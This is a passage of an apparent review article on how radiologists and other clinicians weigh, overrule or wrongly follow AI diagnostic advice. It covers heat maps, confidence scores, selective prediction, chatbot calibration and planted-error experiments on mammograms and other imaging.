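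The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms in healthy patients. This implies that specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, or roughly four fewer false alarms among the 43 normal scans. The AI missed two of the seven lesions, so if the heat maps had merely persuaded radiologists to follow it, the radiologists should have missed more lesions too, but they didn't. This looks like the selective effect that a useful explanation should have, with *r* larger than *w*, although seven lesions is a small sample. Radiologists with the heat map did only slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 82.2%, and no group worked without AI.

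A smaller study suggests the opposite. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

These studies may disagree partly because their readers differed in expertise. An explanation can point to something the reader would have missed, which helps non-specialists most and requires only that the advice be correct. It can also give the reader something to check, but the reader then needs the skill to judge it. In Chanda's study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified moles gained slightly more from the explanations, while the group that lost the most accuracy rarely did such examinations.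 This finding and Senoner's result with radiologists both fit the second use, but no experiment has yet compared specialists and non-specialists using real explanations of both right and wrong advice.

Checking also depends on whether the explanation covers the step where the error occurred. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI for staging, which means rating how far a cancer has spread. Explanations tied to individual lesions let radiologists check those lesions for errors, and their confidence in the AI fell when they found any. But the same explanations did not let them check how the system had got from the lesions to a stage. The explanations that radiologists trusted most followed clinical reasoning more closely but took more mental effort.

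### Explanation or validation

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues published a critique called *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, Ghassemi's team argues that testing a model thoroughly, both where developers built it and elsewhere, can address doubts about its reliability without the problems that explanations bring. One such problem is confirmation bias, as in the example of the highlighted mole.

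The reader experiments mostly support the critique. Explanations added little to accuracy in the melanoma and brain MRI studies, where the model was well tested, and they did little to limit the harm from a bad model. Senoner's study is the main exception. But testing a tool's overall accuracy doesn't show how often it is right when it disagrees with an expert.

Chanda and colleagues reply that testing is important but not enough, because doctors need to see specific, recognizable features before they can justifiably trust a tool. Their experiment showed trust, but it did not show the benefit to patients that they expect to result from it.

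Explanations have other uses, especially finding faults before a tool reaches the clinic. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a model for chest X-rays, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 of its heat maps and found visible attention to image artifacts in 9 of them. The model had classified all 100 images correctly, so its accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. A developer can compare hundreds of maps, notice that they often highlight bones, and retrain the model, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to notice this in a single patient they were also trying to diagnose.

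### Confidence scores

An expert who can't see why an AI reached its result might still see its confidence score, which in principle is what the expert needs to settle a conflict. Suppose a radiologist is right about 90% of scans like the one in dispute, the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, and its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that they match its accuracy. When the two conflict, the chance that the AI is right then depends heavily on its confidence score.

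| AI's confidence | Chance that the AI is right in a conflict |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

A radiologist who is right 90% of the time should overrule a conflicting AI result if the AI's confidence is well below 90%, and should probably accept it if the confidence is well above 90%. At 90%, either is equally likely to be right, even though the score sounds convincing. A confidence score can therefore settle a conflict, but only if experts compare it with their own accuracy and it stays calibrated on the scans they find hard.

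Experts show little sign of using the scores this way. Chanda's tool displayed its confidence alongside the explanation, and clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones (average trust scores of 6.96 and 6.95). They trusted the AI more when it agreed with them (7.55 on average) than when it didn't (4.8). In the 2022 experiment with boxes and comparisons, the stated confidence made no significant difference to how useful physicians found the advice. The researchers had chosen the percentages at random, so physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. The radiologists who used CheXpert did respond to its probabilities, but the middling ones made them less accurate.

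A simpler display might work better than a percentage. At the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, described a system for mammograms that sorts the AI's predictions into three zones. Radiologists can rely on a positive result in one zone and a negative result in another. In the third, the prediction is uncertain and they should use their own judgment.

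*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (93% in the article's summary). Specificity, positive predictive value and the overall measure of how well readers separated cancers from healthy scans did not differ significantly.

The impressive sensitivity figures come from an unusual set of scans. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared were free of cancer, compared with well over 99% in real screening. The test must therefore have included a very high share of cancers, as the Singapore reader study did, so its results may not hold in a clinic. Some of the gain in sensitivity could also come from readers becoming more willing to call any scan suspicious. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and for tests in more varied screening populations.

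### Tools that stay silent when they may be wrong

A more drastic option is *selective prediction*, in which the tool withholds results that are likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the expert. This would prevent many conflicts. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a doctor who gets no prediction performs the same as a doctor working without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians again assessed three possible causes of respiratory failure, but this time they also chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each read three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the tool withheld the wrong predictions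 and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message meant neither yes nor no before they could continue.

The table covers only the diagnoses for which the tool withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction. About nine in ten of those predictions were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
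|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases diagnosed in patients without them | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and withholding those predictions eliminated nearly all of that drop. But compared with clinicians working alone, those whose tool withheld its prediction diagnosed fewer diseases that patients didn't have and seem to have missed more diseases, though that increase could be chance. Missed treatments also rose, from 31% to 42%. That increase was statistically significant, and it matters because untreated respiratory failure may be more dangerous than an unnecessary drug.

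The most likely explanation is that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to those diseases and away from the others. If the tool shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatments with the tool than alone (37% compared with 35%), while the rate for the others rose from 30% to 43%. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, but training might help.

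A real tool would be worse at withholding the right predictions. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A tool in a hospital could use only its own uncertainty, so it would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones with high confidence. An expert who had learned that the tool withholds uncertain predictions might find the wrong predictions it shows especially hard to overrule.

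### Chatbots that give reasons

General chatbots can read a scan, write out their reasoning and state how sure they are, which might make them seem transparent. RadLE 2.0, a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes how 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases, rating their confidence from 0 to 4 or answering "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A model that answered everything with full confidence and was right half the time would therefore score zero overall.

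Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. In the first version of the test, in September 2025, the best model's accuracy was about 30%, against the radiologists' 83%. Most of the remaining gap in points came from confident mistakes. Several models would have scored higher if they had answered fewer cases, especially the open-weight models and those built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are dated, but a radiologist who disagrees with a chatbot still has reason to ask how often its confident answers are wrong.

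In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's explanations help radiologists diagnose more accurately. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. A control group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

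Radiologists were most accurate when they received step-by-step reasoning from the model. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who received only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting its mistakes. When its diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a bare diagnosis. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from cases where GPT-4 was right. Some of it came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning and 15 with a bare diagnosis. In the cases where every format was equally right or equally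 wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% without it, which is not a significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favored showing the reasoning, so the reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

The ranked list had a worse effect. Doctors draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one idea too early, but radiologists who received one from GPT-4 adopted its first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. In every format, radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was incorrect as when it was correct.

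This is discouraging because a written reason can be much easier to check than a heat map. The radiologists in Spitzer's study could have checked many of GPT-4's claims against the images, but either they didn't or they didn't let the comparison change their minds.

The design of an explanation may affect whether people check the image. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked readers' eyes as they used AI advice on chest X-rays. Readers checked the image more when the explanations were designed to be compared with it. A useful explanation should encourage this checking, but checking doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. In Jabbour's study, the biased model's heat map was directly over the X-ray, and many clinicians still followed the model.

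## How experts decide to look again, overrule or accept

An explanation can give an expert something to check, but the expert still has to decide whether to check it. That decision has roughly five steps. The expert notices that the AI's result conflicts with their own view, judges how sure they are of that view, judges how far to trust the tool in this case, and estimates how much time and effort another look would take. Finally, they look again, overrule the AI or accept its result. This can take seconds, and experts often skip steps.

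### Weighing oneself against the tool

In the main experiment of *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2021), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 47 medical students and newly qualified doctors to think aloud while judging from CT scans whether patients had COPD. Each participant diagnosed one patient alone and two with an AI's advice, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers had made up the advice but told participants it came from an AI with 90% accuracy. The scan and a table of lung measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants could have caught the wrong advice.

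Participants were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice contradicted a correct first diagnosis 36 times, and at least 12 of those participants abandoned their diagnosis.

Participants who noticed a conflict first compared how much they trusted their own ability in general with how much they trusted the tool's. If they trusted one much more, they decided at once. Participant 12 repeated his own diagnosis. Participant 20 had correctly suspected COPD, but reminded herself that she was no expert and switched to the AI's wrong answer. She said that in a real clinic she would have asked a specialist.

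If neither belief won, participants went back to the patient's data, though many of them checked only one side.

| Response to a conflict | What the physician checks | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Nothing | Keeps own diagnosis |
| Favoring the AI | Nothing | Adopts the AI's |
| Self-justification | The evidence behind their own diagnosis | Keeps own diagnosis |
| Supporting the AI | Evidence that the AI is right | Adopts the AI's, or a compromise |
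| Explaining away | Evidence that the AI has made an error | Keeps own diagnosis |
| Active consideration | Both sides | Either |

Participant 11 saw signs of COPD, but the AI predicted none. He supported the AI by settling on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both the signs and the prediction. That diagnosis was wrong, and a real patient might have gone without treatment. Participant 17 was right to overrule the AI, but she blamed its mistake on a single lung-density value, and the researchers had planted no such error in the data.

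People who explained away the AI's prediction were about as confident in their decisions as those who weighed both sides, so having a satisfying explanation for why the AI erred is poor evidence that it was wrong.

Jussupow and colleagues conclude that only active consideration works well for both right and wrong advice. This is plausible, but few participants fell into each group, and those who weighed both sides may simply have been better at reading scans. Deferring to the AI was also more reasonable than it looks. If a doctor is right 77% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the tool is right in about 73% of their conflicts. Participant 20's choice to defer was sensible given the figures she had, but she was wrong to rely on them when she could have checked.

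### Accepting part of the advice

A treatment with several parts leaves more room for compromise than a yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians the records of four real patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, an AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

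Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three either took its whole recommendation or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, 12 clinicians, *negotiated*, Sivaraman and colleagues' term for accepting some parts of the advice and rejecting or delaying others. One of them didn't object to a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Negotiators were more willing to follow the AI when the patient seemed stable, so they were considering how much harm a mistake could do as well as how likely it was.

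By the researchers' count, the AI had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions and completely changed 12. In the other 15, the clinician took only part of the advice, so a study that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would misdescribe them. The advice may also have pushed clinicians toward options that neither they nor the AI would have chosen alone. Of the 36 decisions that differed from what most senior doctors chose without AI, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation.

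One clinician who overruled the AI and kept to the original plan said the recommendation had still raised more doubts than usual. The study can't show whether the negotiators did better than the clinicians who ignored the AI, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients.

### What another look costs

Eleven of the sepsis clinicians said they would want to examine the patient. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would walk into the room, raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. This kind of examination gives clinicians evidence the AI didn't have. Urbanside's chest radiologists checked the AI's results more quickly, but mostly by looking again at images it had already analyzed.

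Radiologists care a great deal about how long it takes to check an AI prediction. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, and all of them said that speed affected whether they would use a tool. Three would accept false alarms if there weren't too many and they were quick to check. A common example was pulmonary embolism, where a miss can be fatal. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down much, while three would give up some time if patients benefited.

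Whether a second look is worth the time depends mostly on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the radiologist. Suppose a second look takes 30 seconds and reveals four in five of the real findings the radiologist missed. If 1% of the conflicting flags are real, the radiologist needs about 125 looks, or just over an hour, to catch one missed finding. If 20% are real, it takes about six looks, or three minutes. Even a look that finds nothing may help the radiologist, since jurors may judge a missed diagnosis less harshly if the radiologist looked again.

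### Lung clots in one hospital system

Think-aloud studies can reveal people's reasons, but they are small and the answers don't affect any patient's care. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis examined the records of 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists at eight American sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites installed an AI that detects clots between 2019 and 2022, and 53,880 of the scans had an AI result. When the AI detected a clot, the radiologist got an orange alert with a preview of the key image and a heat map. A negative result produced only a gray indicator.

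The average radiologist agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The paper attributes this gap to radiologists accepting negative results more readily, but the breakdown of all the scans with an AI result suggests a simpler explanation.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

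Radiologists disagreed with the AI about equally often in each direction, in 1.7% and 1.6% of scans. They agreed with a larger share of its negative results than its positive ones because most patients don't have a clot, so a similar number of disagreements is a smaller share of the negative results. Likewise, the AI's result matched 98% of the radiologists' negative findings and 85% of their positive ones.

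Radiologists who agreed with an alert had not necessarily accepted the AI's advice. For the typical radiologist, more than 99% of alerts arrived after the case was already open, so many who agreed may have found the clot themselves. The hospital recorded only the signed diagnosis, not what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's result, so automation neglect can't be measured from its records as it was in the chest X-ray experiment.

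### Passing alerts by and checking them

The software also recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the alert's preview image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of alerts the group viewed this way | Agreement when the AI detected a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
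| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who rarely viewed the preview agreed with the AI as seldom as those who viewed it most, but the paper suggests that their reasons differed. Those who rarely viewed it may have ignored alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who viewed it most may have checked the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, how often a radiologist overrules the AI may not show how carefully they considered its evidence.

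The evidence for this idea is thin, though it fits the contrast in Jussupow's experiment between ignoring the AI and explaining it away. Every cursor movement counts as one minute of viewing, so a glance and a careful check look the same in the data. Doubt may also cause the viewing as well as follow from it, because radiologists who doubt the AI have good reason to open the preview, while those who have already seen the clot don't need to.

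The averages also give every radiologist equal weight, but the 44 least busy read only 300 scans between them, roughly 30 of which had a positive AI result, so chance could easily produce extreme rates for some individuals. A better test would compare the alerts a radiologist viewed with the alerts the same radiologist didn't view, and determine which patients had clots.

### Why rejections fell

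The rate at which radiologists rejected positive results fell from about 30% to 12% by the second year, then roughly leveled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Either would reduce rejections, but with very different effects on patients.

Suppose the AI flags a clot in 100 scans each year, and 80 of the clots are real. The figures below are invented, but their totals match the observed rejection rates.

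| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Second year, if they merely deferred | 6 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

Radiologists can err by rejecting an alert for a real clot or by accepting a false alarm. If they learned which alerts to believe, they would make far fewer errors. If they merely deferred to the AI, they would miss fewer clots but treat more healthy people with blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. To distinguish learning from deference, researchers would need to know which of the AI's results were correct, but the hospital's records contain only the diagnosis the radiologist signed, with no independent answer to compare it with.

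Other changes could have contributed. The developer integrated the alerts better into the reading software, and the hospital may have encouraged radiologists to follow them for fear of missed diagnoses. Five of the eight sites installed the AI later than the other three, so the later averages cover a different mix of hospitals.

The diagnosis rate is only weak evidence. If the AI detected clots in about 11% of scans throughout, the fall in rejections should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The paper reports no noticeable change, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so an increase of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

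Radiologists also didn't all change in the same way. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of positive results to rejecting none. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from 65% to 30% by the second year but was back at about 50% by the fifth. So some radiologists were still overruling the AI after years of use. The rebound doesn't prove that anyone regained their skepticism, because the radiologists at the 95th percentile may not be the same people each year.

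### Patients who came back for another scan

A later scan might show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right, but of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days.

| First scan | Both found no clot on the next scan | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot | Only the AI found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% | Not reported |
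| Only the AI found a clot | 65% | 31% | About 4% | 0% |

Judging by the percentages, the first row covers only about 48 patients and the second about 26. They are also a selected group, because doctors repeat a scan when a patient is still ill or the first result worries them. Patients were more likely to return if only the radiologist had found a clot (9.4%) than if both the radiologist and the AI had found none (3.5%). Nobody knows what a second scan would have shown in the patients who didn't have one.

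Even for patients who had a second scan, that scan can't establish whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first, because a clot can dissolve with treatment and a new one can form. When both had found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the next scan only 36% of the time. So if only the radiologist had found a clot and it was gone by the next scan, the radiologist might have been wrong, or the treatment might have worked. In the 31% of rejected alerts that were followed by a clot both agreed on, the radiologist may have missed a clot on the first scan, or a new one may have formed since.

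### Endoscopists who kept their first answer

An experiment with known answers can show whether the AI results that experts overrule are actually wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's esophagus. Laboratory examination of tissue had already established the correct answers. The endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice nearly 16% of the time, but that is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was wrong. The study also gives more detailed figures on the conflicts.

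| Conflict between the first answer and the AI | Decisions | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, endoscopist wrong | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| AI wrong, endoscopist right | 70 | 20 (29%) |

The endoscopists were only slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Their final answers were correct in 44% of the conflicts, whereas always following the AI would have made them correct in 77%. Their main problem was keeping a wrong first answer. They changed their answer in only 2% of the cases where the AI agreed with it, so the AI probably caused most of the switches in conflicts.

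The 77% wouldn't hold in an ordinary clinic, because more than half of the 96 videos showed cancer or precancerous changes.

The endoscopists did have one useful clue to the AI's reliability, which was whether its heat map stayed steady or flickered. The map was steady in 82% of the cases where an endoscopist changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where advice led to a new error. Yet although the endoscopists were confident in their own judgment, they had little idea of when to apply it. In interviews afterwards, they often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

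### What experience does

The evidence is mixed on whether more experienced doctors overrule an AI more often. In the lung-clot study, radiologists in their first five years after medical school agreed with 83% of the AI's positive results, while those more than 20 years out agreed with 81%. The groups in between agreed slightly more often, and none of the differences between experience groups was statistically significant. Agreement did differ by gender, with women agreeing with 88% of positive results and men with 82%, but this could be a chance finding because the study tested several traits.

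Sivaraman and colleagues found no apparent link with seniority either. Five of the seven clinicians who ignored the AI were senior physicians, and so were both of those who always accepted some of its advice.

In the Barrett's study, when the AI contradicted a doctor's wrong answer, experts corrected it in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and the other doctors in 70 of 183 (38%). With only four experts, that difference could easily be chance. The study reports that experts were more reluctant to trust the AI, because they were more likely than the others to change a correct answer to a wrong one despite correct advice. But the AI had agreed with their first answer in those cases, so they are a poorer measure of how doctors respond to conflict, and the experts made only five such changes.

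Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience, who ignored correct advice more often than the novices did. However, eight of the 12 saw the advice only after giving their own view, whereas the novices in the main experiment saw it from the start. Doctors at every level ignored the AI's advice more often when it came after their own view, so the order could explain some of the apparent effect of experience.

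Experience may also change the kinds of mistakes doctors make. Novices sometimes based their first diagnosis on the AI's advice, which none of the experienced radiologists did. The experienced radiologists were more likely to look for a diagnosis that fitted both their own findings and the AI's. When the advice was wrong, they were right in eight of 12 cases, which was not significantly more often than the novices.

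Better doctors should overrule a tool more often. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the doctor's. The tool is right in 75% of its conflicts with a novice who is right 75% of the time, but in only 32% of its conflicts with an expert who is right 95% of the time. If both doctors overruled it equally often, at least one of them would be giving it the wrong weight. A study that reports only how often each group overrules the AI therefore can't show which group handles conflicts better.

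### Whether to read the scan before seeing the AI's result

Breast radiologists in the preference study wanted to see the AI's marks only after their own review, and the FDA required that order for older detection software. A reader who commits to a view first can't simply copy the AI, but may be reluctant to change that view.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's findings on X-rays immediately with others who had to finish their own analysis first. Those who finished their own analysis first seemed more likely to disregard the AI. Those who saw its findings immediately agreed with it more, even when it was wrong, but they also performed slightly better and agreed more with one another. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to ask for a second opinion. Having to reopen a finished diagnosis may therefore discourage radiologists from checking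 it, as well as from deferring to the AI.

When Jussupow and colleagues repeated their experiment with 21 novices who saw the advice last, fewer built their diagnosis on it and many more ignored it. Their accuracy with either right or wrong advice didn't differ significantly from accuracy in the main experiment, although the group was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's thus seems both to protect a reader's judgment and to make it harder to change. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In breast screening, where about 1% of the conflicting flags are cancer, a reader loses little by being hard to persuade, provided they still look at the flagged spot. In the Barrett's experiment, where the AI was right in most conflicts, the endoscopists did much worse than they could have because they stuck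 to their first answers.

Experts who form an opinion before seeing the AI's can still revise it. Urbanside's chest radiologists always formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result, yet Dr. T still added two nodules that he had passed over. He could re-examine the images, and the tool showed him where to look.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer has another advantage, which accuracy figures for individual readers don't capture. When a radiologist and an AI reach the same diagnosis separately, their agreement is some evidence that it is right. That agreement may add little to the AI's answer if the radiologist saw it first and was influenced by it.

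## When experts follow AI advice that is wrong

Experiments in which an AI gives wrong advice suggest that experts who give AI advice too little weight are still vulnerable to its mistakes. Radiologists often adopt an AI's errors, even after 15 years or more in the job, and sometimes in the same experiment in which they reject its correct answers.

### How planted-error experiments work

In a *planted-error experiment*, researchers show readers cases with AI suggestions and deliberately make some of the suggestions wrong, without telling the readers which. The researchers then compare the readers' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is correct or absent.

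An experiment can measure the harm done by wrong advice only if it includes readings made without advice. For example, a radiologist might be right 60% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice (the numbers are invented). The gap between correct and wrong advice is 50 points, but the wrong advice did only 30 points of harm. The other 20 points are the benefit of correct advice.

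Wrong AI advice can lead to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an *omission error* by missing something the AI failed to flag, and a *commission error* by giving up a correct judgment because of a wrong AI result. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, trace both terms to earlier work by Mosier and colleagues.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

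In the best-known experiment of this kind, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a more suspicious finding. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for each group.

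| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but there were only five of them, and they still got more than half of those cases wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they overstate the harm that wrong advice did. A rating one category off also counts as an error, even if it would not have changed the woman's care.

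A larger experiment by an overlapping group gives a rough idea of unaided accuracy. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated each breast separately on 15 mammograms, and eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. They had to click to see the suggestion, and when they didn't click, they were right 61% of the time. On that basis, correct suggestions raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 33. But the radiologists chose when to skip the AI, so the cases may not be comparable.

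The reported percentages also make it possible to work out how 100 typical decisions divided up.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist was right | 57 | 8 |
| Radiologist gave the AI's wrong answer | – | 17 |
| Radiologist gave a different wrong answer | 16 | 2 |

Radiologists made the same error as the AI in 17 cases and differed from its correct suggestion in 16. They would have made some of the 17 errors without the AI, and in some of the 16 cases they hadn't looked at its suggestion. Even so, neither general distrust of AI nor general deference to it describes this group well. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases, but when the radiologists disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time.

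AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they rated the mammogram first, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Rating first therefore gave little protection, unlike in the veterinary study described earlier.

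Heat maps cut both rates in half, to about 17% and 18%. Every radiologist used the heat maps in the last of three rounds, so practice might explain part of the improvement. The altered recommendations could also have made the maps unusually informative. A map from the unaltered model would fit the original recommendation better than the altered one, and a reader might notice the mismatch. But when a model makes a real mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty calculation. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant benefit from heat maps that a senior radiologist drew by hand for their study.

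### Cancers the AI missed

Radiologists at the University of Nottingham and elsewhere studied a commercial tool's real mistakes rather than invented ones. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's national breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The software marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

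The researchers chose a test set in which the software had been wrong in 28 of 60 cases. It had missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 healthy women. In the other cases, it had found 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women.

| AI's mistake | What the figure measures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Median share of cancers readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Flagged a healthy woman | Median share of healthy women readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

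The fall from 71% to 39% measures harm much better than the gap in Dratsch's study, because the same people read the same mammograms both times.

The other result is odd because wrong flags seem to have made the readers more accurate. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers reviewed these flags quickly and superficially. But readers who ignored a false flag should have recalled nearly four in five of these healthy women, as they did without AI.

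A low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, even though the software had marked three areas. It had given those areas low scores of 35, 35 and 10.

Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so its effect is hard to separate from that of order. General reluctance should also have made readers miss more of the 26 cancers the AI had marked, so their results on those cases would help settle the question.

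The eye tracking only partly explains the missed cancers. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. That seems a small change to explain such a large loss, but an average for the whole reading could hide a bigger change at the tumor. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

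In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked tissue would help when the AI marks the cancer but hurt when it doesn't.

### Why the same profession does both

Radiologists may find it easier to check a mark than the absence of one. They can check a mark by looking at one spot, but to check whether the software has missed something, they have to search the whole image as carefully as if the software weren't there. This could partly explain why radiologists rejected 97% of the marks from early detection software, while other experiments that Roy and colleagues cite found that such software's errors made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided.

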